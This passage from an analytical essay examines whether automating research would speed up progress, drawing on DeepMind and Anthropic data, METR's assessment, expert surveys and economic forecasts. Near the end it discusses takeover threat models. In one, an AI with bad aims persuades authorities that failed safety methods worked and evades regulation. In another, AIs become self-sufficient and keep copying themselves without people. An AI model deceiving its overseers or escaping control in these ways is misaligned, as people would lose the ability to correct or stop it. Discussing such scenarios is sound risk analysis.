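Erdil and Barnett estimate that a 1 percent increase in all labor raises output by about 0.6 percent, and that a 1 percent increase in research and development raises it by about a fifth as much. But if the first increase costs 20 times as much as the second, a dollar spent on research labor adds about four times as much to output as a dollar spent on labor in general, or somewhat less once we count the equipment that research also needs. A limited supply of AI workers could therefore add more to economic growth by doing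 research than by doing other work. Erdil and Barnett argue, however, that companies capture only a small part of the benefit of their research and so will put their AI to work on other things.

The order of automation may also differ between fields. Chan and colleagues think that AI research may well be automated before most other work. It is mostly digital, success is often easy to measure, and the companies that build AI have expertise in it and a strong incentive to automate it. Medical research that involves handling tissue samples has none of these advantages. If Chan and colleagues are right about AI research and Erdil and Barnett are right about medicine, progress in AI software could accelerate years before science in general does. AI that automates science as a whole would then arrive in an economy that automation had already changed.

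### A century of biology in a decade

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years, or about ten times the current rate. Amodei already allows for the time that cells, animals and patients take to respond. He says he chose tenfold over a hundredfold partly because experiments take time and often depend on the results of earlier ones. He is very skeptical that AI could achieve a century of progress in a single year.

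His figure is a judgment, not the result of a model, and the head of an AI company has an interest in high expectations. By Amdahl's law, research whose steps must happen one after another can reach his tenfold speedup only if the parts that nobody can speed up take no more than a tenth of the present time. If a drug takes ten years to develop and five of those are spent following patients, development could go at most twice as fast, even if everything else took no time.

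Biology as a whole could still advance ten times as fast if AI found ways around such waits. Researchers could test many drugs at once, better predictions could mean fewer failed trials, and a reliable early sign of whether a treatment works could replace years of follow-up. Each would help more in some areas than in others. Researchers can run many rounds of testing in a year on an infection that clears up in a week, but without a reliable early sign, they might have to wait 25 years to learn whether a drug given at 50 prevents dementia at 75.

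## What has been observed as AI does more of the research

AI has not taken over any science completely, but it already does much of the work in some fields, so we can check whether progress there has sped up. AI research is the best place to look, because the companies that build AI use it heavily in their own work and keep records of it. People interpret those records differently. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on an expert workshop it held in July 2025, describes observers who see AI's growing part in research as a sign that full automation is coming. Others see it as a mundane extension of the tools programmers already had.

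### Google DeepMind's steady pace

AI wrote 25 percent of Google's new code in October 2024, 50 percent by the fall of 2025 and 75 percent some months later, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* ("AI Has Begun to 'Self-Improve': Are We Really Finished?", 2026) reports that AI was making 91.3 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, by September 2026.

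Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", where "end-to-end" refers to the whole process that produces a new model, not just single steps such as programming. This suggests that research does not speed up in proportion to the share of code that AI writes. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that DeepMind's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The new Argon model scored above the trend, but Google credited this to more computing power and organizational investment.

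DeepMind also classed 11.9 percent of changes as autonomous, meaning that they took fewer than three exchanges with a person. Huxiu says that in the other 88.1 percent, people set the direction, corrected the AI several times or rewrote central parts of the code. Counting exchanges is a rough measure of autonomy. It would exclude a change that took four brief messages of approval but include one that a researcher spent a week thinking about and then requested in a single message. So the figure doesn't mean that people did 88 percent of the work, or that AI would have failed at the other changes without them.

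DeepMind was therefore 91 percent automated by one measure and 12 percent by another in the same month. This gives some support to the definition claim, since whether DeepMind counts as "mostly automated" depends on the measure. But both figures are clear once we know how DeepMind counted. The steady pace is evidence for the prediction claim, because AI came to write nearly all the code without making the laboratory much faster.

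In an interview published on November 29, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities, as The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports. Kavukcuoglu meant AI that helps people design, train, debug and improve its successors, although the phrase often refers to AI that builds them without people.

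The laboratory may have changed in the two months or so between the data and the interview, but both statements could also be true of the same period. As ideas get harder to find, AI could be supplying most of the extra effort needed to keep progress steady. It would then be a major factor in every gain, and progress would have slowed without it. Nobody has published the figures that would show whether this happened at DeepMind. Another possibility is that Google was more cautious in a safety report than its laboratory's chief was in an interview about new models.

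### Anthropic's doubling

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a faster change. Claude, the company's AI, wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic adopted before February 2025 and more than 80 percent by May 2026. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Anthropic's newest model as without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

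These gains speed up overall progress by even less. Redwood Research guesses that even when AI writes 90 percent of the code, engineers become less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. More productive engineers also still need chips for their experiments. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a staff productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that progress would double if AI made the researchers' work about five times as fast. A true fourfold gain would bring Anthropic most of the way to a doubling on Redwood's estimate, but would make little difference on Anthropic's.

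The poll is weak evidence in any case. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of them. It also noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. Randomized trials avoid this last problem. DX's *How much does AI impact development speed?* describes an early one at Google, in which developers with AI finished a programming task in 96 minutes on average, compared with 114 minutes for developers without it. After adjusting for experience and other differences, the researchers put the gain in speed at about 21 percent, with a wide margin of error. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the number is mostly of historical interest. Such a trial also measures only how quickly people finish one assignment, and a laboratory could finish all its assignments sooner and still wait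 just as long for its next model to train.

The best evidence on pace comes from METR, an outside organization whose staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The METR staff would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

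Their estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The drop could mean that Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. It could also mean that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

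Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration, and that it tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. METR thought that other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the company would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. If the pace has risen only to 1.3 times what it was, the same share implies that AI makes progress less than a quarter faster than it would otherwise be.

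AI companies have sped up before without automating much. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, when Claude was still writing only a few percent of Anthropic's code. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. METR compares Anthropic's current pace with a period that falls almost entirely after that change, so the recent doubling is in addition to the earlier speedup. Still, the earlier speedup shows that a jump in pace during a period of automation isn't enough to conclude that automation caused it.

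METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The redactions matter less for the doubling, because Anthropic had a similar figure. In a public report in August, it wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below two. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied 1.97.

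The table compares Anthropic with DeepMind. The 26 percent is Anthropic's figure for the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share was 1 percent as recently as March.

| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | 91 percent (September 2026) | more than 80 percent (May 2026) |
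| Work AI did with little human help | 12 percent (September 2026) | 26 percent (August 2026) |
| Change in the pace of progress | none significant | about twice as fast |

Of the two laboratories, the one where AI wrote more of the code had not sped up. This may mean that the second row matters more than the first, but the companies define autonomous work differently and measure progress on different indexes, and two laboratories are too few to establish a pattern. The comparison does support a modest form of the prediction claim. Someone who knew only that AI wrote most of a laboratory's code could not have said whether the pace of its research had doubled or stayed the same.

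### Getting more from each experiment

Code is now cheap to produce, but computing power for experiments is still expensive. Erdil and Barnett argued that a shortage of computing power would soon stop AI researchers from speeding up progress, however many there were. Davidson answered that good enough researchers would design better experiments and so need less computing power. At the time, there was little data on how well AI could choose experiments.

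*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments, to separate skill at choosing what to try from skill at programming. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and compared the model with the best human attempt on each task. Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts.

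At that rate, a result that takes the best human expert 100 hours of chip time would take the AI about 43, so a company could get 2.3 times as many results from the chips it already has. If experiments are the bottleneck, needing fewer chips for each result eases it directly, unlike writing code faster. *TasteVal* therefore weakens the prediction claim where that claim depends on a shortage of computing power.

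It is harder to say how much this weakens the bottleneck argument. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the efficiency of AI models on these tasks had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, efficiency would increase 16-fold each year, which can't go on indefinitely because even a perfectly chosen experiment uses some computing power. Eight tasks may also be weak evidence about experiments near the size of the largest models, which skeptics consider essential. And a well-chosen experiment can still take a long time. If a training run lasts three months, choosing the right one may save researchers from doing a second, but they still have to wait three months for the result.

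AI does less well on other tests of research judgment. Anthropic chose 129 moments from real work sessions in which one of its researchers had gone off course, and asked various models what they would have done next. Its best model in November 2025 made the better suggestion 51 percent of the time, and its best in April 2026 did so 64 percent of the time. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, was the judge. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* answers no, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. An AI can use fewer resources than experts on a given research task and still be unable to run a research program.

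### Counting tasks, and timing the whole

Several groups want to track automation more systematically than by counting lines of code. Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations and the tasks they involve, but it's nearly useless for tracking the automation of AI research. The closest occupation has 15 tasks, and the first, analyzing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, could describe almost anything an AI researcher does.

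Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, published in June 2026, offers a more detailed list. It breaks the work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. For example, one group of tasks covers watching training runs, catching problems and getting the runs back on course. Denain, Kwon and Ho, who compiled the list, split a task in two whenever they thought AI might automate its parts at very different times. They then rated each task from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing; at 3, it does large chunks under close direction; at 4, it does most of the task while a person supervises; and at 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

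A list like this is a good answer to the definition claim, at least for AI research. "Fully automated" could mean a rating of 5 on every task, and people who disagreed about whether AI had reached that point could identify the tasks they disagreed about. But the ratings are subjective, as Epoch admits, and the list is based on how people do research now. AI systems might never need to write a memo summarizing their findings, because they could share them another way, and they might do work that no human researcher does, which the list would miss.

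The ratings are less useful for predicting pace. Suppose AI scored 5 on all but three tasks, and one of the three was deciding whether to begin a large training run. The average would be close to perfect, but every project might still be delayed until a few people decided. Conversely, if one task was holding everyone up, automating it could speed up the whole laboratory even though the average barely rose.

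As its engineers produced more code with Claude, Anthropic found that human review of the code became a new bottleneck, and employees also came up with far more ideas and projects than the company could pursue. Claude now checks every proposed code change before it is merged. From a test on old code, Anthropic estimated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai service. Further automation may therefore shrink a human bottleneck that earlier automation created, but a reviewer that misses about two thirds of such bugs can't yet replace human reviewers. A count of automated tasks would include both code writing and code review as progress, without showing that automated code writing had created the need for automated review.

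Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics and distinguish the extent of automation from its effects. To measure extent, companies could record how researchers divide their time, how often AI makes important decisions, and what share of research spending goes to capital, such as computers, instead of staff. Other metrics track how fast AI advances, whether safety research keeps up, and whether people can still oversee the work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that no single metric is reliable. For example, the share of spending that goes to computers rises when AI replaces researchers, but also when a company buys more chips for its experiments.

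Records of how researchers spend their time would be especially useful because they could show which human tasks hold up the rest of the work. A company whose researchers spent most of the day reviewing AI's work would have a different bottleneck from one whose researchers mostly waited for results. Cunningham and colleagues list other figures that companies could publish, including how fast their algorithms improve and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI for research. Without that data, outsiders can't tell whether a company that uses more AI labor and progresses faster is getting a lot of progress for the amount of labor or just using a great deal of it.

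### A theorem and a drug

The contrast between fields is sharper than the one between companies. Mathematics and theoretical computer science need no laboratory, patients or approval, so if bottlenecks outside the AI hold research back, we should expect AI to advance fastest there. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, as Dan Kagan-Kans (November 2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*.

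Also on October 26, OpenAI released an AI refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the puzzle of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions can all be true together. If it were true, the time needed to solve the hardest such puzzles would have to grow exponentially with their size. OpenAI's refutation came with a proof that a computer could check line by line. Anthropic also posted a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the main algorithm on October 16 with no human input. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026).

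Drug research has moved more slowly. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a treatment for scarring of the lungs. The company announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026) that the drug's Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval, had begun on September 9. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. Better AI might speed up recruitment and paperwork, but not the wait to see whether the drug works. In discussing its hopes for self-improving AI, Anthropic concedes that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

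Mathematics and medicine differ most in how researchers find out whether an idea is right. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of its researchers and engineers, describes this as the biggest question that AI in science raises for governments and funders, who will need some way to validate large numbers of AI-generated ideas. In mathematics, a computer can do much of this by checking proofs written in a suitable formal language, and other mathematicians can build on the result the same week. Nobody has a comparable way to check a drug. The contrast suggests that AI speeds research up most where checking is quick and inexpensive, which supports the prediction claim for medicine and weakens it for mathematics. It also supports the earlier point about definitions, since some work in mathematics could already nearly count as automated, while clinical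 trials plainly do not.

But this compares only a few famous cases, and they differ in much more than whether they need a laboratory. The models behind the autumn's proofs were among the strongest in existence, while a drug that entered its final trial in September must have come from AI of some years earlier. We also count a theorem as finished when someone has proved it, but a drug only when doctors can prescribe it. The difference in speed would look much smaller if we counted drug research as finished once someone had found a promising molecule, or mathematics only once a theorem had led to a useful product.

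The successes are also the most widely reported cases. P versus NP, the most famous open problem in theoretical computer science, was still open after the same systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. To find out how much AI has accelerated mathematics, we would need to know how many comparable problems mathematicians solved per year before and after they had AI, and how many they would be solving now without it. To test the role of laboratories fairly, we would need to give both fields the same AI and compare the change in each. It would also help to follow drugs through each stage of development, because AI could have made the search for molecules ten times as fast without changing how long trials take.

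### While people still do part of the work

In all these cases, AI did only part of the research. People chose most of the problems, steered most of the changes at DeepMind and ran the drug trials. The cases are therefore limited evidence about a milestone at which AI does all the research.

Neither DeepMind's experience nor METR's doubling shows whether full automation would bring an explosion in progress. At DeepMind, AI wrote 91 percent of the code and progress didn't speed up. A skeptic can expect the same as the percentage rises, but someone who expects an explosion from full automation would also have predicted this result. If every task is essential, the few that people still do can hold progress back until AI takes them over, and only then would the pace rise sharply. METR's doubling could be the start of a self-sustaining acceleration, or a gain that levels off once AI has improved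 everything it is good at improving.

Cunningham and colleagues call the second possibility a growth spurt and describe two ways it could happen. AI may be able to improve only one of two processes that training requires, so the other soon limits progress, as in Amdahl's law. Or the process AI is improving may be close to its own limit. For example, a program that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can at most double that. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an improvement takes few resources, so growth spurts are a real possibility in the kind of work where AI now looks strongest.

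Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as it can. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the gain depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and that the result doesn't mean real training runs go 52 times as fast.

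The nearest thing to an observation of full automation is an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026. It gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between how well the weak supervisor did on its own and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power, and designed every experiment themselves. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. AI did nearly all of the research, and did it better than the human researchers, on one small project with a score that a computer could calculate, but nobody has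 yet run the same experiment on a whole field.

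## What a bottleneck changes in a forecast, and what it leaves alone

Anyone who forecasts when research will accelerate is making two forecasts. The first is the date on which AI reaches some milestone. The second is how long progress then takes to speed up, and by how much. A bottleneck can push back the date or lengthen the delay, depending mostly on how the forecaster has defined the milestone.

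### Two definitions, one acceleration

In an invented example, AI becomes able to do all the cognitive work of research in 2030. By 2036 it also does all the laboratory and approval work, and progress accelerates in 2038.

Two forecasters who expect the same events in the same years can seem to disagree seriously about AI because they define the milestone differently. One whose milestone covers only cognitive work might say that it arrives in 2030 and that acceleration follows eight years later, in 2038. Another who also counts laboratories and approvals would say that the milestone arrives in 2036 and that acceleration follows two years later, also in 2038.

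| Milestone | Date | Delay before progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| AI does all cognitive research work | 2030 | 8 years |
| AI also does laboratory and approval work | 2036 | 2 years |
| Progress has accelerated | 2038 | none |

Now suppose both forecasters learn that legislators will require humans to handle approvals for four years longer than expected. The first leaves the milestone at 2030 and lengthens the delay to twelve years. The second moves the milestone to 2040 and leaves the delay at two years. Both now expect acceleration in 2042. A critic who tells the first forecaster that 2030 ignores approvals is right, but that date was never meant to include them, so the objection matters only if the delay leaves them out too.

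Because both forecasters call their milestone "automated science", it's easy to mistakenly combine one's date with the other's delay. The early date plus the short delay gives 2032, six years too early, and the late date plus the long delay gives 2044, six years too late.

The two years between 2036 and 2038 are harder to remove by redefining the milestone. Suppose they are the time it takes to see whether the new drugs worked for patients in the first fully automated trials. That wait involves no human work, so adding more human activities to the milestone's definition can't include it. Only a definition by effect includes the wait, and then the milestone is the acceleration itself. Anyone who defines the milestone by human work therefore needs a separate estimate for physical waits.

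A definition can also be so broad that the milestone comes too late to serve as a warning. If the definition required AI to take over literally all the human activities, and people kept one harmless task until 2045, such as a countersignature that took seconds, the milestone would be reached seven years after progress had accelerated.

### When researchers hear a different question

Real forecasters seem to react strongly to the choice of milestone. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a later round of the survey that produced the scattered dates of 2017. The later round surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the fall of 2023. Some of them estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. Others, chosen at random, estimated when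 all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do each one better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast reached 50 percent only in 2116, 69 years later.

The gap was more than sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Respondents must be reacting to something in the questions, because carelessness alone would have made the gap smaller in some years or reversed it. Grace and colleagues do not know what the cause is, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking through real jobs may have made automation seem further off. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks". Or they may have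 been forecasting when employers would adopt the machines, although the instruction in both questions was to "think feasibility, not adoption".

If either of the last two explanations is right, the two groups were much like the two forecasters in the invented example. One group gave a date for what AI could do at a desk, and the other added the physical and institutional work. But answers to another question count against the explanation based on physical work. The survey asked people to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. People thinking mainly of physical work would presumably have named manual jobs such as plumbing, but the most common category was computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, followed by jobs in the life, physical and social sciences, with 77.

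AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also asked separately about what follows the milestone. Respondents had to assume that machines able to do every task would exist at some point, and then say how likely it was that "the rate of global technological improvement will dramatically increase", for example by a factor of ten. The median answer was 20 percent within two years of that point and 80 percent within thirty. So the typical respondent thought a large acceleration was likely eventually but would probably take more than two years, even with such machines.

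Those two medians were exactly the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Over the same period, the date for "every task" moved from 2061 to 2047. Researchers changed their minds about when the milestone would arrive without changing their minds about what would come after it, which we would expect if they treat these as separate questions. (People also like round numbers, so the medians may hide small shifts.)

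AI Impacts asked the follow-up question about acceleration only for "every task", not for the other milestone. In the invented example, a broader definition comes with a later date and a shorter delay. If the researchers who gave 2116 expected technology to speed up decades before then, they might agree with the other group about the future and differ only about what to call it. If they expected the speed-up after 2116, the two groups would disagree about the future itself. Without that follow-up, we can't tell which they expected.

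Another question, closer to the science-automation milestone, was about the argument that if AI does "nearly all research and development", technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. Of 299 respondents, 29 percent thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24 percent gave it about even odds, and 47 percent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. For anyone who believes that the last few tasks set the pace, the answer depends on which tasks "nearly all" leaves out.

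Karnofsky, who relied on an earlier survey in this series, worries that respondents imagine something weaker than the question describes. He argues that machines that did literally every task better and more cheaply should be enough for an explosion in productivity. But respondents may picture AI that does slightly less, or AI that matches human intellect but can't do certain jobs in practice because people don't instinctively trust it. In that case their date is too early for the milestone as written. A reader who takes the survey's date and assumes that machines able to do everything would have almost immediate effects makes the same mistake as the person who added two years to 2030. The median of 20 percent within two years fits Karnofsky's suspicion, but it also fits respondents who took the question literally and expected experiments and construction to take time.

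The forecast dates have proved unreliable. In 2023, respondents expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, but the proofs of autumn 2026 came after three. AI Impacts has since published results from a 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle describes advanced AI as coming "sooner than we thought". The gap between the two wordings' dates is better evidence about how people understand milestones than either date is about AI.

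### Newer dates for narrower milestones

Some recent surveys leave out physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional "in every primarily non-physical occupation". It has to do so on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

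The 2050 date applies only if the event happens this century. Including the 20 percent chance that it doesn't, the experts' even-odds date is closer to 2057. The definition excludes robots and allows for some failures and expensive AI, so on that basis alone the event should come well before AI Impacts' 2047. But different people were answering, and they were forecasting when a majority of the panel would agree that the event had happened, which could be some time after the capability exists.

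AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a much earlier date for "human-level machine intelligence", which it defines as AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. Participants in its forecasting exercise, who on the whole expected fast progress, gave a median of 2030. AI Impacts uses a similar label, "high-level machine intelligence", for AI that can do every task, cognitive or not, and both shorten their label to HLMI. Someone who compared the two dates without checking the definitions would attribute the whole seventeen-year gap to disagreement about AI.

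| Survey | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, forecasters | Every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Grace and colleagues, AI researchers | Every task | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, AI researchers | All occupations | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Nearly all non-physical professional work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Nearly all non-physical professional work | 2047, if before 2100 |

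The institute's panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture did. Yet the median expert's forecast implies only about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. Averages and medians aren't strictly comparable, but some experts evidently expect AI to have an enormous impact before it reaches the milestone of doing nearly all desk work.

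### Economists who grant the capability

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes predictions about AI and growth as "joint forecasts" of what AI will be able to do and how fast it will spread. To separate the two, the study asked people to forecast the US economy under three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous researchers can "collapse years-long research timelines into months or even days". The survey told respondents that the scenarios described capabilities, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of integrating AI could delay its use. A capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people.

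The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), reports forecasts collected between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance. Their median forecast for economic growth in 2050 was 3.5 percent a year under that scenario, and 2.5 percent without assuming any scenario. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that the AI experts' median was 5.3 percent. No group forecast growth close to the tenfold rise, to around 30 percent, that defines transformative AI.

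These economists assumed a capability close to automated science but expected growth to rise by only one percentage point. Some argued that AI would raise productivity unevenly, because human labor would remain a bottleneck in parts of the economy. Others pointed to the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity, or the years it takes to build power plants and data centers. Narayanan and Kapoor add that producing new findings isn't the bottleneck in science, so making findings easier to produce would not bring the growth that people expect.

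This is good evidence that the prediction claim is a mainstream view among economists, but weaker evidence that it is true, since nobody has seen an economy with such AI. The economists weren't very sure either, and their 80 percent intervals for growth in 2050 under the rapid scenario ran from 1 to 7 percent. That scenario also has AI surpassing people at "most" tasks, and in a model with weak links, automating most tasks leads to a very different long-run growth rate from automating all of them. We therefore can't infer from their 3.5 percent forecast what the same economists would expect if AI could do everything.

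Karger and colleagues also measured where the disagreement came from. Only 5.2 percent of the variance was between the scenarios, where it would reflect disagreement about AI capabilities, and the rest was within them (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment*, 2026). Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy and much less about how soon it will exist.

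That may be right, but the method probably exaggerates it. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, while the long-run economic forecasts are for 2050. Two economists could imagine the same AI in 2030 but disagree about whether it would then stall or go on to master everything by 2050. The calculation would count this disagreement about capabilities as one about economic effects.

### What can happen before growth

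A growth rate of 3.5 percent isn't small by historical standards, though it may sound disappointing in a forecast of automated science. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that annual growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3 percent and was remarkable for how long it lasted. A society can also change in ways that matter more than growth in its output.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, focuses mainly on what he calls the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He argues that this point, like faster growth, would be a delayed effect of AI capabilities. The two may depend on different capabilities and have different delays, so anyone who expects both at about the same time has to explain why.

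Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the point of no return might come first. Speeding up the whole economy requires AI that is cheaper than the workers it replaces, but a political faction might gain a great deal from a single very capable system that cost a million dollars a day. New products take time because they need designs, tests and factories, and established companies will defend their markets. Conquest can be faster, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. If its developers' safety methods had failed, an AI with bad aims might only need to help persuade the authorities that the methods had worked, which many respected people would already believe. He also cites a suggestion by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that regulation could keep AI from transforming the economy until AI was powerful enough to get around the rules.

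In each of these cases, the bottleneck delays growth but does little to delay the danger. In the invented example, AI can do all cognitive research work from 2030. If it's equally good at other cognitive work, it could also draft laws, break into computer networks and advise generals. Progress doesn't accelerate until 2038, so someone watching economic statistics for signs of danger might see nothing unusual for eight years. The narrow milestone is more useful to that person, even though it poorly predicts when growth will rise.

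Slow adoption could also make the eventual growth more sudden. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, robots and self-driving cars take years to spread, and meanwhile research accelerates. By the time the older inventions begin to raise output, far more powerful ones are ready, and growth goes from 3 percent a year to 300 percent without a period at 30 percent in between.

Kokotajlo calls this a strong opinion, lightly held, and grants that the point of no return could just as well come at the same time as faster growth, or years after it. He shows that growth is an unreliable warning, but not how likely any of the scenarios is. Most of them require an AI, or a group of people using one, to want control.

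### Weak links work in both directions

Charles Jones, the economist whose models best support a slow forecast, is not entirely reassured by it. He argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks. Strengthening any link but the weakest does little for a chain, while damaging any link can do great harm. His example is AI that is superhuman at software engineering and little else. It would not make the economy grow much faster, but a malicious person could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

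The formula for weak links shows how lopsided this can be. In an economy of ten equally important tasks with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, output would rise by 11 percent if AI made one task infinitely productive. If somebody used AI to cut one task by 90 percent, output would fall by 47 percent. The same cut would have reduced output by only 9 percent if the tasks had been perfect substitutes.

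The figures leave out repairs, reserves and defenders with equally good AI. Attackers also have weak links. A bank theft may need only software, whereas an attack that depends on physical materials takes time, equipment and people willing to help. So the argument applies best to harms that someone can cause entirely through computers. For those harms, the milestone that matters is narrower than automating science and arrives earlier.

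### AI that could live without people

Cotra proposes self-sufficient AI as a milestone, which she chose for its connection to the most extreme risk. An AI population would be self-sufficient if, after every human suddenly died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". To do that, the AIs would have to keep the power on, repair buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon and etch the silicon into chips. As materials ran short or the environment changed, they would also have to discover new science and invent new technology far beyond what people know now. The milestone therefore includes automated research, though mainly research that helps AI survive.

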